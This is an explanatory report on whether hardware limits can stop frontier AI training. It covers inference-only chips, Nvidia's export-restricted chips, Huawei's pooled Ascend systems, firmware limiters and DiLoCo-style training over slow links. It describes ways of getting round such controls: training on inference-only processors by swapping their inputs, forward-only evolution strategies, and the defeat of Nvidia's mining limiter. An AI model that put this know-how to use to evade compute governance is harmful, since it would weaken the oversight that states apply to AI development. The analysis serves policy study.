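# Can hardware limits prevent frontier AI training? Restricted chips, pooled chips and low-communication training

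## How training differs from running a model, and whether a chip can do only one

AI chips are processors that multiply large tables of numbers at high speed, and developers use them for both training and inference. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, by computing how each should change to reduce error. Inference runs the finished model to produce outputs, without changing the weights. Many AI chips can do both, and an operator can switch a server between them by changing its software.

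Some proposals in AI governance depend on separating training a model from running it. If a chip could run models but not train frontier ones (the most capable of their day), a government might allow its export to a rival, and states that had agreed to halt large training runs could keep their data centers open for everything else. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey of how states could check one another's compliance, Scher and Thiergart (2024) see an excellent opportunity in such chips if the danger comes from training and not from the models already running.

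An inference-only chip runs models efficiently but is impractical for training them, either by design or because of an enforced restriction. How impractical it must be depends on who wants to train. Scher and Thiergart are considering well-funded states, and they doubt that doubling the time or the number of chips needed for a training run would stop one. A useful restriction must increase the time or chips needed by far more than a factor of two, while having little effect on ordinary users.

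### The two processes, step by step

A language model handles text as tokens, fragments about the length of a short word. During inference, the chips first process the whole prompt at once and store intermediate results, called the key-value cache. They then generate the answer one token at a time, running through all the model's layers in order for each token. Prompt processing is limited mostly by arithmetic speed, while generation is limited by memory speed because the chips must fetch the weights again for every token.

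Training starts with the same forward pass. The chips run a batch of text through the layers, compare the model's prediction for each next token with the real one, and summarize the errors in a single number, the loss. In the backward pass, or backpropagation, the chips work from the last layer to the first, computing how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The result is the gradient, which gives a direction and size of change for each weight and is therefore about as large as the model. A rule called the optimizer uses the gradient to update every weight, and the process repeats with new text. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, repeats this over trillions of tokens.

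No single chip could train a frontier model in a useful time, so developers divide the work. In data parallelism, several full copies of the model (replicas) process different text and combine their gradients. In pipeline parallelism, successive layers sit on different chips, which pass intermediate results forward and gradients back. Both need fast links. For a model of 70 billion weights at two bytes each, the gradient is 140 gigabytes, and in ordinary data parallelism every replica has to share its gradient at every step. Inference produces text, which takes only a few bytes per token. It also spreads a large model over several chips, but groups of chips answering different users exchange almost no data. Scher and Thiergart estimate that efficient inference needs dozens to low hundreds of closely linked chips, while large-scale training needs thousands. Proposals for interconnect caps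 depend on this gap, which low-communication training narrows. A limit inside the chip itself has to depend on some difference between the computations used in training and inference.

### Three products of the same kind

Most of the arithmetic in a model comes from layers that multiply an input by a table of weights. For one input x and one weight w, the output is y = xw. Suppose the loss rises at a rate g as y increases. Then it rises at a rate gx as w increases, and at a rate gw as x increases. The backward pass consists of these two multiplications, repeated for every weight and every token.

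In full size, let X be the table of inputs with one row per token, W the weights, and G the table of rates for the outputs Y. A layer then needs three products:

- Forward: Y = XW
- Gradient for the inputs, which the layer below needs: dX = GWᵀ
- Gradient for the weights, which the optimizer needs: dW = XᵀG

The raised T means that rows and columns are swapped, which the chip does by reading its memory in a different order. All three products are matrix multiplications, and each takes one multiplication and one addition per weight per token. Inference computes only the first, so it takes about 2 FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) per weight per token, while training computes all three and takes about 6. A circuit that can compute the first product can also compute the other two.

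Engineers have tried training on chips that their makers offer only for inference. In *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used the neural processors in two Qualcomm phone platforms, whose software exposes only forward products with stored, compressed weights. They wrote low-level routines that feed the weights into the input meant for activations and the gradients into the input meant for weights. The chip then computes the gradient for a layer's inputs (dX) from the copy of the model it already holds. They trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small add-on matrices, so they didn't need the gradient for the original weights (dW).

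Kumaresan (2026), in *Orion*, went further and trained a model of 110 million weights from scratch on Apple's Neural Engine, for which Apple provides no training software. The work built on other developers' reverse engineering of Apple's private interfaces, and the training completed 1,000 steps in 22 minutes. The Neural Engine computed Y and dX, and the ordinary processor beside it computed dW and ran the optimizer. The model is hundreds of times smaller than a 70-billion-weight one and ran on a single machine, so the result provides little evidence about the cost of a frontier run. It does show that a lack of training software is a weak restriction.

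A stricter version of this approach would deliberately block backpropagation in software. Scher and Thiergart rate its feasibility as low, estimate that it would take 2 to 15 years to develop, and add that it may be impossible. It would probably require replacing all AI software with approved libraries and preventing developers from writing anything outside them.

### Memory

Training needs memory as well as arithmetic. The formula for dW contains X, so the chips have to store every layer's inputs, called activations, until the backward pass reaches that layer. AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, also stores two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient squared. Developers usually add a master copy of the weights at four bytes each, because rounding to two bytes would erase small updates. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese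 model family, describes four-byte master weights even for parts of the model whose final weights are four-bit.

For 70 billion weights a common arrangement comes to this:

| Stored item | Bytes per weight | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Working copy of the weights | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradient | 2 | 140 GB |
| Master copy of the weights | 4 | 280 GB |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 | 280 GB |
| Running average of its square | 4 | 280 GB |
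| Training, before activations | 16 | 1,120 GB |

Inference needs the working copy of the weights and the key-value cache. An Nvidia H100 holds 80 GB, so the training state fills fourteen H100s, while the weights alone fit on two. *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute* (Ma, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for small models. Running a model with 1.5 billion weights took 8.5 GB, and training it took roughly eight times as much. Training a model with only 355 million weights took more memory than a 24 GB card has.

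A cap on memory therefore stops a hobbyist with one card, but it does much less against a cluster, because training software can divide the optimizer state among all the chips in a run. A model of one trillion weights needs 16 terabytes of state, which is 1.6 GB per chip when spread over 10,000 chips. Activations need additional memory, but the chips can discard most of them and recompute them during the backward pass, which adds about a third more arithmetic. To make memory the obstacle for such a cluster, a regulator would have to cut it to a few gigabytes per chip. At 1.6 GB per chip, an operator would need more than 300 chips to hold one copy of the same model for inference, even at four bits per weight and with no room for users' text. Tighter memory limits would affect inference on long documents first, because they fill the cache.

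### Low precision

Chips can also differ in numerical precision. *AI Accelerators for Large Language Model Inference* (2025), a survey of chip designs, reports that training typically requires 16-bit numbers, while 8-bit or 4-bit integers are often enough for inference. A chip with only 4-bit multipliers would therefore seem to be a natural inference-only chip, and its users would lose some quality only on models that handle coarse rounding badly.

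That distinction was already weakening when the survey appeared. Scher and Thiergart thought precision was unlikely to separate the two jobs reliably, pointing to large language models trained in 8 bits. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-weight model trained on 10 trillion tokens with a 4-bit format, which reached a loss close to that of an 8-bit run. By the rule of 6 FLOP per weight per token, the run took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about a fourteenth of the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares recipes on medium-scale models and leaves open whether its conclusions hold for larger production runs.

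The 4-bit recipe relies on random rounding and on transformations that spread out extreme values, and it keeps some layers in higher precision. Zheng and colleagues found that without such measures, an ordinary 4-bit inference format destroyed the gradient on one model of 4 billion weights. A regulator could therefore break the published recipe as it stands by requiring chips to have no higher-precision arithmetic at all. But an operator can build higher-precision multiplication from 4-bit operations. An 8-bit integer splits into two 4-bit halves, so multiplying two 8-bit integers takes four 4-bit multiplications and some additions. If only a few layers need this, the fourfold penalty applies to a small part of the work. The operator could also run those layers on other processors.

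### A fixed order of operations

A stronger design would wire the chip so that data can move only from the first layer to the last, with no path for dX or dW. According to Scher and Thiergart, some current inference chips are probably hard to train on for a similar reason, since they perform operations in the order inference uses and lack the matching operations for the backward pass. Users of the stronger design would lose flexibility, because a new model architecture might need a new chip.

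Scher and Thiergart expect a highly competent adversary to get around this by moving the missing operations to other chips or by approximating them. The arithmetic above limits the gain from moving operations to other chips. If the restricted chips compute only Y, they do 2 of every 6 FLOP, and unrestricted chips have to do the other 4. The restricted chips then raise the training capacity of the unrestricted ones by at most half, before counting the overhead of moving activations and gradients between them. In Kumaresan's division of labor, where the inference chip also computes dX, they can at most triple it. Both limits are multiples of the unrestricted chips' capacity, so a buyer with few unrestricted chips gains little in either case.

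Approximation is the more interesting threat, because there are training methods that use no backward pass at all. In an evolution strategy, the trainer makes many copies of the model, adds different random noise to the weights of each, runs every copy forward and scores the result. The update is the average of the noise, weighted by score:

ΔW ∝ (1/N) Σ Eᵢ f(W + σEᵢ)

Here Eᵢ is the noise in copy i, σ its size, f the score and N the number of copies. Each step uses only forward passes and about as much memory as inference. Workers can regenerate one another's noise from shared random seeds, so they need to exchange only the scores, one number per copy. Limits on communication would therefore also be less effective against this kind of training.

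For years researchers assumed that such methods could not handle models of modern size. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, reported the first success in fine-tuning every weight of language models with billions of weights. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, then gave the noise a simpler structure, which let training run at up to 91 percent of the speed of pure inference. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-weight model on 32 GPUs for 12 hours and raised its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition from 13 to 30 percent. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that models trained this way more often had at least one correct answer among several attempts than models trained with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method. However, evolution strategies often need substantial computing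 time, according to *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026).

In pretraining, however, a forward-only method that Ma and colleagues tried on a 355-million-weight model, running it twice per step, stalled at a loss near 8.5, while AdamW went below 3.0 in the same number of steps. They attribute the failure to the direction of the gradient estimates. The cosine between one random estimate and the true gradient (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) is about √(2/(πd)), where d is the number of weights being changed. That is 0.00004 for their model and would be 0.000003 for one with 70 billion weights.

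More runs per step improve the estimate, but computation grows quickly. *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) shows that the number of runs has to rise in proportion to the number of weights to keep the relative error constant. Each run also takes more computation in a larger model, so computation per step grows with the square of model size. The paper's main comparison used 8.44 million weights, and under this square rule, going from there to 70 billion would multiply the computation per step by nearly 70 million. Its method reduces the computation by splitting a model into parts that learn separately, which gives up some shared learning. Sarkar and colleagues did pretrain a small 8-bit model with forward passes only, and it beat a similarly sized model trained by backpropagation. But it took about 180 times the GPU-hours, and the backpropagation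 model was trained with a plain optimizer rather than AdamW.

It is not entirely clear why this arithmetic doesn't apply to fine-tuning. Ma and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can adjust only a small set of numbers, which explains the LoRA case but not Qiu's, where every weight changed. Presumably a pretrained model needs much less information to improve on a narrow task. On present evidence, a chip that could truly run only forward passes would rule out frontier pretraining but leave a good deal of later training possible.

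Such a chip could also assist a pretraining run elsewhere. Ma and colleagues computed exact gradients on one training machine and used forward-only devices to estimate the curvature of the loss, which the optimizer uses to decide how far to move each weight. A 770-million-weight model reached its target loss in 3.9 hours instead of 7.5. However, each step needed 1,024 extra forward evaluations, and they simulated the inference devices on the same eight H100s that did the training. Inference chips have a more ordinary role in reinforcement learning, where much of the work is generating answers to be graded.

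### Weights that cannot change

Training rewrites every weight at every step, while inference needs new weights only when the operator loads a new model. Scher and Thiergart list monitoring memory for these changes as a possible way to distinguish the two, though they say it is unclear how to build this or how reliable it would be. Zheng's swapped inputs suggest one difficulty, since the multiplier treats whatever arrives at its weight port as a weight, and a trainer can send the actual weights through the other port.

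A chip with physically permanent weights could run a model but not train it. Apple's Neural Engine has a weaker version of this restriction, because its compiler builds the weights into each program. Kumaresan at first had to recompile the program after every training step, which took 4.2 seconds, but then found that replacing the weight files and reloading the program took half a second.

In 2026, Taalas, a company in Toronto, announced a chip whose weights cannot be replaced. The chip, HC1, has Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, wired into the silicon. Bajic's announcement for the company, *The path to ubiquitous AI*, gives a speed of 17,000 tokens per second for each user, nearly ten times that of the best alternative, at a tenth of the power. Nobody can pretrain a new model on such a chip, because the transistors that would hold the new weights already hold Llama's. Evolution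 strategies fail too, because they need to add noise to the weights.

The design also has drawbacks for inference. Heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports that the HC1 can run only Llama 3.1 8B. Bajic concedes that its mix of 3-bit and 6-bit weights reduces quality somewhat, and says Taalas needs two months to turn a new model into hardware. Buyers would therefore depend on the manufacturer for every improvement, which customers will dislike, though an exporting government may welcome it. The chip also accepts LoRA adapters, so a small set of weights remains writable. An operator could in principle tune those with forward passes alone, but the result would still be a modified Llama 3.1 8B.

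It is doubtful that hard-wired chips will stay separate from chips that can train models. AMD (2026) announced in August that it had agreed to acquire Taalas and planned to combine Taalas's technology with its own Instinct GPUs. In a machine that combined them, only part of the hardware would be limited to running models.

### How long it would take, and against whom

Scher and Thiergart concluded that making an inference chip sufficiently inefficient at training, and keeping it so, may prove "extremely difficult or effectively impossible." Their main reason was that once such chips were common, researchers would have a motive to invent training methods that suit them. They wrote in November 2024, before the 4-bit pretraining run and the large evolution-strategy experiments. Both developments went in the direction they feared, even though neither was aimed at defeating a restriction. The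 hard-wired chip is the best evidence against their conclusion, although it meets their standard by being unable to load a new model.

They estimate that designing and testing an inference-only chip would take two years or more, before mass production could begin. The chips would matter for an agreement only once they made up a substantial share of all computing power, because the general-purpose chips already in data centers could still be used for training. Ansari's review places hardware-embedded enforcement among the least mature mechanisms for governing AI. It cites an estimate that a related device, an on-chip meter of computation, would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to deploy widely.

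Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful that chip restrictions would work against weaker opponents. A company under domestic law has less expertise than a state in getting around the restrictions, is more inclined to obey, and employs people who might report it. A fixed order of operations could be enough to stop such a company, even if a determined government would get past it.

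## What happened when chips were sold with limits

Since 2021 Nvidia has sold chips with deliberate limits, at first to discourage cryptocurrency miners and later to comply with US export rules on China. These chips show what buyers do with a chip that is slow at one thing and fast at the rest, though Nvidia designed none of them to be inference-only. Huawei's systems built from weaker Chinese chips show how far using more chips can make up for weaker ones.

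### Slower links: the A800 and H800

In October 2022 the US government began requiring a licence to export a chip to China if it reached thresholds for both arithmetic speed and interconnect speed. The interconnect threshold was 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), the speed of Nvidia's A100. A chip with a slower interconnect was exempt from the rule however fast its arithmetic, so Nvidia made versions of its chips with slower interconnects but the same speed at the arithmetic used in AI. The A800's interconnect runs at 400 GB/s, compared with 600 for the A100, and the H800's runs at 400, compared with 900 for the H100.

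DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means its layers contain many small subnetworks (experts) and send each token to only a few of them. It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token. According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took less than two months and used 2.664 million GPU-hours, and the full training used 2.788 million. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, renting the chips for the full training would cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs.

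In V3's training, sending tokens to the chips that held their experts took about as long as the computation, so the run would have taken roughly twice as long if the two had not overlapped. DeepSeek's engineers therefore wrote DualPipe, a pipeline-parallel schedule that pairs a forward pass on some of the text with a backward pass on other text, so that one computes while the other's data is in transit. According to the report, nearly all of the communication then took place during computation.

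*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how else DeepSeek adapted to the slower links. The company avoided tensor parallelism in training because it was inefficient over those links. Tensor parallelism splits a single layer across chips, which must then exchange partial results at every layer. The export rule had slowed the links inside a server but not the network cards between servers, so DeepSeek gave each eight-chip server eight fast cards. It also changed the model so that each token's eight experts sat on at most four servers instead of up to eight, which halved the worst-case traffic between servers. Sending tokens to their experts as 8-bit numbers halved that part of the traffic again.

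The loss of speed seems to have been small. Zhao and colleagues put V3's training at about 250 billion operations per token. Averaged over pretraining, that is about 386 trillion operations per second for each chip, or 39 percent of the H800's 16-bit peak. *Ban the H20*, Somala's essay on export policy, gives 30 to 50 percent as the usual range for training. The 39 percent somewhat overstates V3's efficiency, since V3 did most of its multiplications in 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high. Communication also occupied up to 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, although a run on H100s would have needed some units for communication too.

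Nobody trained the same model on H100s, so the exact penalty is unknown. A link limit may also slow training more in clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, which the largest developers already had. But at the scale of V3, cutting link speed by more than half mainly meant more engineering work for DeepSeek, which then released its communication software publicly. The number of chips seems to have been the tighter limit. DeepSeek's network design could have connected 16,384 of them, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept it to just over two thousand.

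Slow links also affect inference. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) says that DeepSeek runs V3 on 32 H800s to process prompts and 144 to generate answers. Zhao and colleagues calculate that network cards like DeepSeek's cap generation at 67 tokens per second for each user, while the links in Nvidia's newer 72-chip systems would allow about 1,200. Both figures are theoretical ceilings, but they suggest that limiting every link equally is a poor way to restrict training without slowing inference. Later proposals keep the links inside a pod fast and restrict those leading out of it.

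### Slower arithmetic: the H20

The October 2023 rule dropped interconnect speed as a criterion. Its main measure was total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. The threshold was 4,800. A second measure divided TPP by chip area. The H800 computes as fast as the H100 and has a TPP of about 15,800, so exporters now needed a licence for it. Somala notes that Chinese companies had already stockpiled it by then.

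Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, keeps the full 900 GB/s links but computes much more slowly. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 15 percent of the H100's 989 trillion. It also has more memory than the H100 (96 GB against 80) and reads it faster (4.0 terabytes per second against 3.4). Because memory speed limits text generation, the H20 is better than the H100 at some inference, and Somala gives it a peak rate 20 percent higher. It comes closest to an inference-only chip of all the chips sold in large numbers under export rules.

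Based on arithmetic speed alone, a trainer needs about 6.7 H20s to replace one H800. DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s to pretrain V3 in the same time, assuming equal efficiency. That penalty is much larger than the doubling that Scher and Thiergart doubted would stop a state, but a large buyer could still buy that many chips. Somala cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that Nvidia made over a million H20s in 2024, most of which probably went to China. DeepSeek would have needed about 1.4 percent of that output.

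Somala wants the US to ban the H20 for another reason: developers now use inference to improve models. Reasoning models write out long solutions, and developers use the good ones as training data. If this is right, selling chips that are excellent at inference helps a rival's research even when nobody pretrains on them.

Under the US rules in force in late 2026, the government decides case by case whether to license exports to China of chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set these thresholds, and Nvidia's H200, which has the same arithmetic performance as the H100 and full-speed links, falls within them. Exporters must declare a chip's interconnect bandwidth, but the rule doesn't limit it. The rule does cap shipments of each product to China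 at half of those to US customers. US rules also require a licence to knowingly supply chips to data centers that give companies headquartered in China more than 12 million TPP in total.

The data-center threshold took effect on 19 November and corresponds to about 760 H100s. Linked data centers are counted together, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. US policy has thus moved from weakening each chip toward limiting how many a Chinese company can use. There is no record yet of how well the threshold works. On 18 November, Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China after selling $2.4 billion of them in a quarter.

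### Pooling weaker chips

A buyer who can't get strong chips can connect more weak ones. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 of the company's Ascend 910C chips in 48 servers. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes a network that links every chip to every other, with several times the bandwidth of the ordinary network between servers.

Huawei's system delivers about 230 PFLOPS at 16 bits (one PFLOPS is a quadrillion operations per second), compared with about 162 for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which links 72 chips. Each Huawei chip is a little over a quarter as fast as an Nvidia chip, but Huawei makes up for this by using more than five times as many. In 2025, SemiAnalysis gave higher figures for both systems, 300 and 180 PFLOPS, and estimated that Huawei's draws about four times the power. On either set of performance figures, Huawei's system uses more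 than twice as much electricity per operation.

Large pools also break down more often. CloudMatrix 384 uses nearly 7,000 optical transceivers, which tend to fail more often than the copper cables inside Nvidia's rack. In ordinary training, one failed part can halt the whole run until the software restores a saved copy of the model. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Matching that cluster's peak speed would take about 27,000 Ascend 910Cs. If they failed at the same rate per chip, the run would stop slightly more than once every two hours, though frequent saves would keep the lost time manageable.

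The two papers on CloudMatrix 384 deal with serving models, so the evidence on training comes from other sources. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion weights, on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascend chips. At an estimated 6 FLOP per weight per token, the run took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly three times as much as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining and just above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Huawei also trained Pangu Ultra MoE, with 718 billion weights and 39 billion in use for each token, on about 6,000 Ascend chips, and reached 30 percent of their peak speed. These are among the largest models whose developers have documented training on Chinese chips. By outside estimates, the largest US runs of 2025 used more than ten times as much computation.

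Pooling doesn't help with a shortage of chips. Somala reports that Huawei planned to make 100,000 of its 910C chips in 2025, and that only 40 percent of the chips coming off the production line were usable. At 0.6 PFLOPS each, 100,000 chips would equal about 60,000 H100s. That is more than enough to train another Pangu Ultra, but Huawei's customers need those chips too.

### Firmware limits and the mining limiter

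A manufacturer can also leave the hardware at full strength and restrict it through software. Nvidia tried this in February 2021 with the RTX 3060, a graphics card it wanted to keep for gamers. When the card detected the algorithm for mining Ethereum, then the main cryptocurrency mined on graphics cards, it halved the mining speed. Nvidia said that a secure handshake between the driver, the firmware and the chip would prevent anyone from removing the limiter. Within weeks, Nvidia itself published a driver for developers that lacked the limiter. It strengthened the limiter on later cards, but mining software had recovered about 70 percent of the full speed by August 2021 and all of it by May 2022.

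The stray driver was a mistake that a more careful company could avoid. It is more worrying for an inference-only chip that programmers found ways to run mining at full speed, even though the limiter had to recognize only one fixed, public algorithm. Training is much harder to recognize, because the backward pass uses the same kind of multiplication as inference and developers keep changing their methods. The bypass also needed only software, so once one programmer had written it, every miner could download it.

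Unlike the mining limiter, which restricted what a chip computed, a TPP threshold restricts how much it computes, whatever the task. The threshold doesn't depend on detecting training, so rewriting the training program won't get around it. But it slows inference as much as training, except where memory is the bottleneck, as with the H20.

Several proposals would limit how much a chip can compute after it is sold. Ansari describes offline licensing, in which a chip falls to 1 percent of its performance when its licence expires. Intel has sold a similar product, Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for a fee. An on-chip meter would count operations against an allowance and stop the chip when the allowance ran out. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and link traffic, but engineers built them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for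 a meter because firmware can access them. A stronger design would scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each able to halt part of it. Ten thousand blocks would take up about half a percent of an H100's transistors, though Ansari doubts that blocks so small could contain the necessary protection against physical attack.

*Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the technical volume of a study of such guarantees, discusses how to keep owners from removing these controls. With secure boot, a chip runs only firmware signed cryptographically by the manufacturer, and with rollback protection it refuses firmware older than a stored version number. Requiring a signature would not have prevented Nvidia's mistake in 2021, because the driver was Nvidia's own. An expiring licence might have contained the mistake by forcing owners to update.

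Petrie and Aarne also propose sealing the controls in an enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it, which is enough for checking past use. Limiting future use requires a tamper-responsive enclosure, which permanently disables the chip if someone tampers with it, because a government that no longer minds being caught could break a tamper-evident seal. Petrie and Aarne would also make licence renewal depend on evidence that earlier work followed the rules. Auditors would then judge what the chips had computed, and the chips would only have to enforce the licence.

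Ansari rates how close these mechanisms are to use. A "near-term" mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research, one that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is something nobody has a clear path to building.

| Mechanism | What it controls | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing training from usage data | What a cluster computes | Deployable now with cooperative cloud providers; near-term against evasion |
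| Remote checks of a chip's software | Which firmware it runs | Near-term with commercial features; requires R&D to resist states |
| On-chip metering | How much a chip computes | Requires R&D |
| Hardware-enforced licensing | Whether a chip may keep running | Requires R&D |
| Sealed processor that monitors the chip | Either, depending on the rules loaded | Requires R&D |
| Limits on links between chips | How many chips can work together | Near-term outside the chip; speculative inside it |

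Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with such controls built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development. Retrofitting existing servers, for example by replacing their network cards, would be faster, but an owner could more easily separate the added part from the chip.

Physical protection is harder to defeat at scale than the mining limiter was, because an attacker has to open and alter each chip in a laboratory. Ansari considers doing this to thousands of chips economically implausible even for a state, and worries more that a state could plant a flaw at the factory, which would affect a whole production run. Ansari therefore proposes that protection should make cheating cost companies more than compliance, and make cheating by states likely to leave evidence.

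### Cost, delay and the number of chips

Somala defends export limits despite DeepSeek's success, arguing that the first thresholds were too narrow and that controls take one to two years to have their full effect. On this view, a limit is worth having if it makes every training run slower and more expensive, even if it doesn't make training impossible. The H20's weak arithmetic performance and the electricity use of Huawei's chips do make training slower and more expensive.

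The objection is that these penalties apply to each chip, while training depends on the whole cluster. Ansari points out that export controls depend on a way to stop buyers from combining weaker chips but do not provide one. Pangu Ultra shows that a determined company can combine thousands of them. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own chip development.

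The objection seems right about limits on single chips, but limiting the number of chips makes a large difference. DeepSeek could have pretrained V3 in under two months with as many H20s as it wanted, but would have needed about a year with only 2,048. A run ten times as large would have taken a decade on those 2,048 chips. For an exporter trying to stay ahead, a year's delay may be worth the lost sales. An agreement to halt large training runs needs a delay closer to a decade, so it would have to control how many chips can work together.

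## Experiments in training over slow connections

A limit on how many chips can work together fails if separate groups of chips can train one model over slow links. Ordinary data parallelism doesn't allow this, because every replica must share its gradient at every step. Epoch AI's essay *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary data parallelism would take about 5,000 years over home internet connections that upload 60 megabits per second (Mbps). Since 2023, researchers have reduced the traffic by factors of hundreds to thousands, and in March 2026 one group published a 72-billion-weight model trained over the internet.

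### How DiLoCo works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the method behind most of these experiments. The name stands for Distributed Low-Communication training, and the algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Every replica starts from the same shared weights, θ.
2. Each replica trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data, with an ordinary optimizer such as AdamW.
3. Replica m subtracts its new weights θₘ from the shared ones and sends the difference, θ − θₘ.
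4. The replicas average all M differences: Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ − θₘ).
5. A second, "outer" optimizer uses Δ to update θ, and every replica copies the result.

The simplest outer update is θ ← θ − ηΔ, where η sets the size of the step. With η = 1, it replaces the shared weights with the average of the replicas' weights. Douillard and colleagues got better results with Nesterov momentum, which also carries forward part of the earlier updates. Each replica sends a difference as large as a gradient, but only once every H steps, so total traffic falls by a factor of H. The drawback is that the replicas' weights diverge while they train separately.

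Original DiLoCo leaves the links idle most of the time, then sends everything at once while the chips wait. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025, *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*) split the model into fragments and sent each on its own schedule while training continued. A fragment is slightly out of date by the time it comes back, so the replica blends it with its current weights. They also cut each transmitted number to 4 bits. When they trained a model with 1 billion weights on 250 billion tokens, with H = 100, the data exchanged fell from 4,418 terabytes to 11, and the final loss was the same. They calculate that over a 1 gigabit per second (Gbps) link the run would take under 9 hours instead of 1,097.

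In April 2026 a Google team removed the need for replicas to keep pace with one another (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*). Each replica exchanges fragments with a central synchronizer that runs on ordinary processors. The synchronizer waits for a minimum number of replicas, which can be just one, and then for a short grace period. It counts replicas that have processed more text more heavily, and a replica that fails can rejoin later. The team tested this on two generations of Google's chips with a 2-billion-weight model. The chips were busy all the time, compared with 84 percent of the time when every replica had to wait for the slowest, and benchmark scores were about the same. Without the grace period, the average score on vision tests fell from 37.0 to 25.7.

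### Compressing the updates

An update to a model with 72 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, is 144 GB and takes 3.2 hours to send at 100 Mbps. If each training step took 40 seconds and the replicas exchanged updates after every step, the chips would spend about a third of one percent of the time computing. Exchanging updates every 30 steps would raise that to only 9 percent, so the updates also have to be smaller.

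Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used a method called SparseLoCo to shrink the update in *Covenant-72B*. It divides the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrinks from 65,536 bits to 896, a factor of 73. (The paper gives a factor of 146, which corresponds to starting from four-byte numbers.) This reduces the 144 GB update to about 2 GB, which takes 160 seconds to send at 100 Mbps, once every 30 steps. The chips could then compute for 88 percent of the time, not counting the time needed to receive the other replicas' updates. Each replica also keeps a record of what it left out and adds most of it to the next update, so small changes that persist are eventually sent.

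### From 150 million weights to 72 billion

The first DiLoCo experiments used models of 60 to 400 million weights. In the main experiment, eight replicas of the model that exchanged updates every 500 steps did slightly better than ordinary data parallelism with the same data and computation. Increasing the number of replicas from eight to 64 took eight times as much data and computation but lowered the loss by only about 0.15 percent.

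In *OpenDiLoCo*, Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024) tried the method on a real network, training a model of 1.1 billion weights with four replicas in Canada, Finland and two US states, over links of 127 to 935 Mbps. The replicas worked alone for about 67 minutes and then took about 5 minutes to exchange updates, so communication took up 6.9 percent of the time. However, eight replicas matched the quality of ordinary training only late in a long run, and Jaghouar and colleagues thought the method needed more work before it could handle larger batches and longer intervals between exchanges.

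The most careful comparison is by Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They tuned ordinary training and DiLoCo separately at seven model sizes. With eight replicas, DiLoCo's loss was 3.9 percent higher than ordinary training's at 35 million weights but only 1.1 percent higher at 2.4 billion, which suggests that larger models tolerate the method better. The trend is less clear above that size. With four replicas, their fitted curves had DiLoCo overtaking ordinary training by 10 billion weights, but its loss there was still 0.3 percent higher, about the same gap as at 2.4 billion. In their simulations of a 405-billion-weight model, keeping the chips computing 95 percent of the time required 324 Gbps links for ordinary training and 13 Gbps links for DiLoCo with H = 300, without any compression of the updates.

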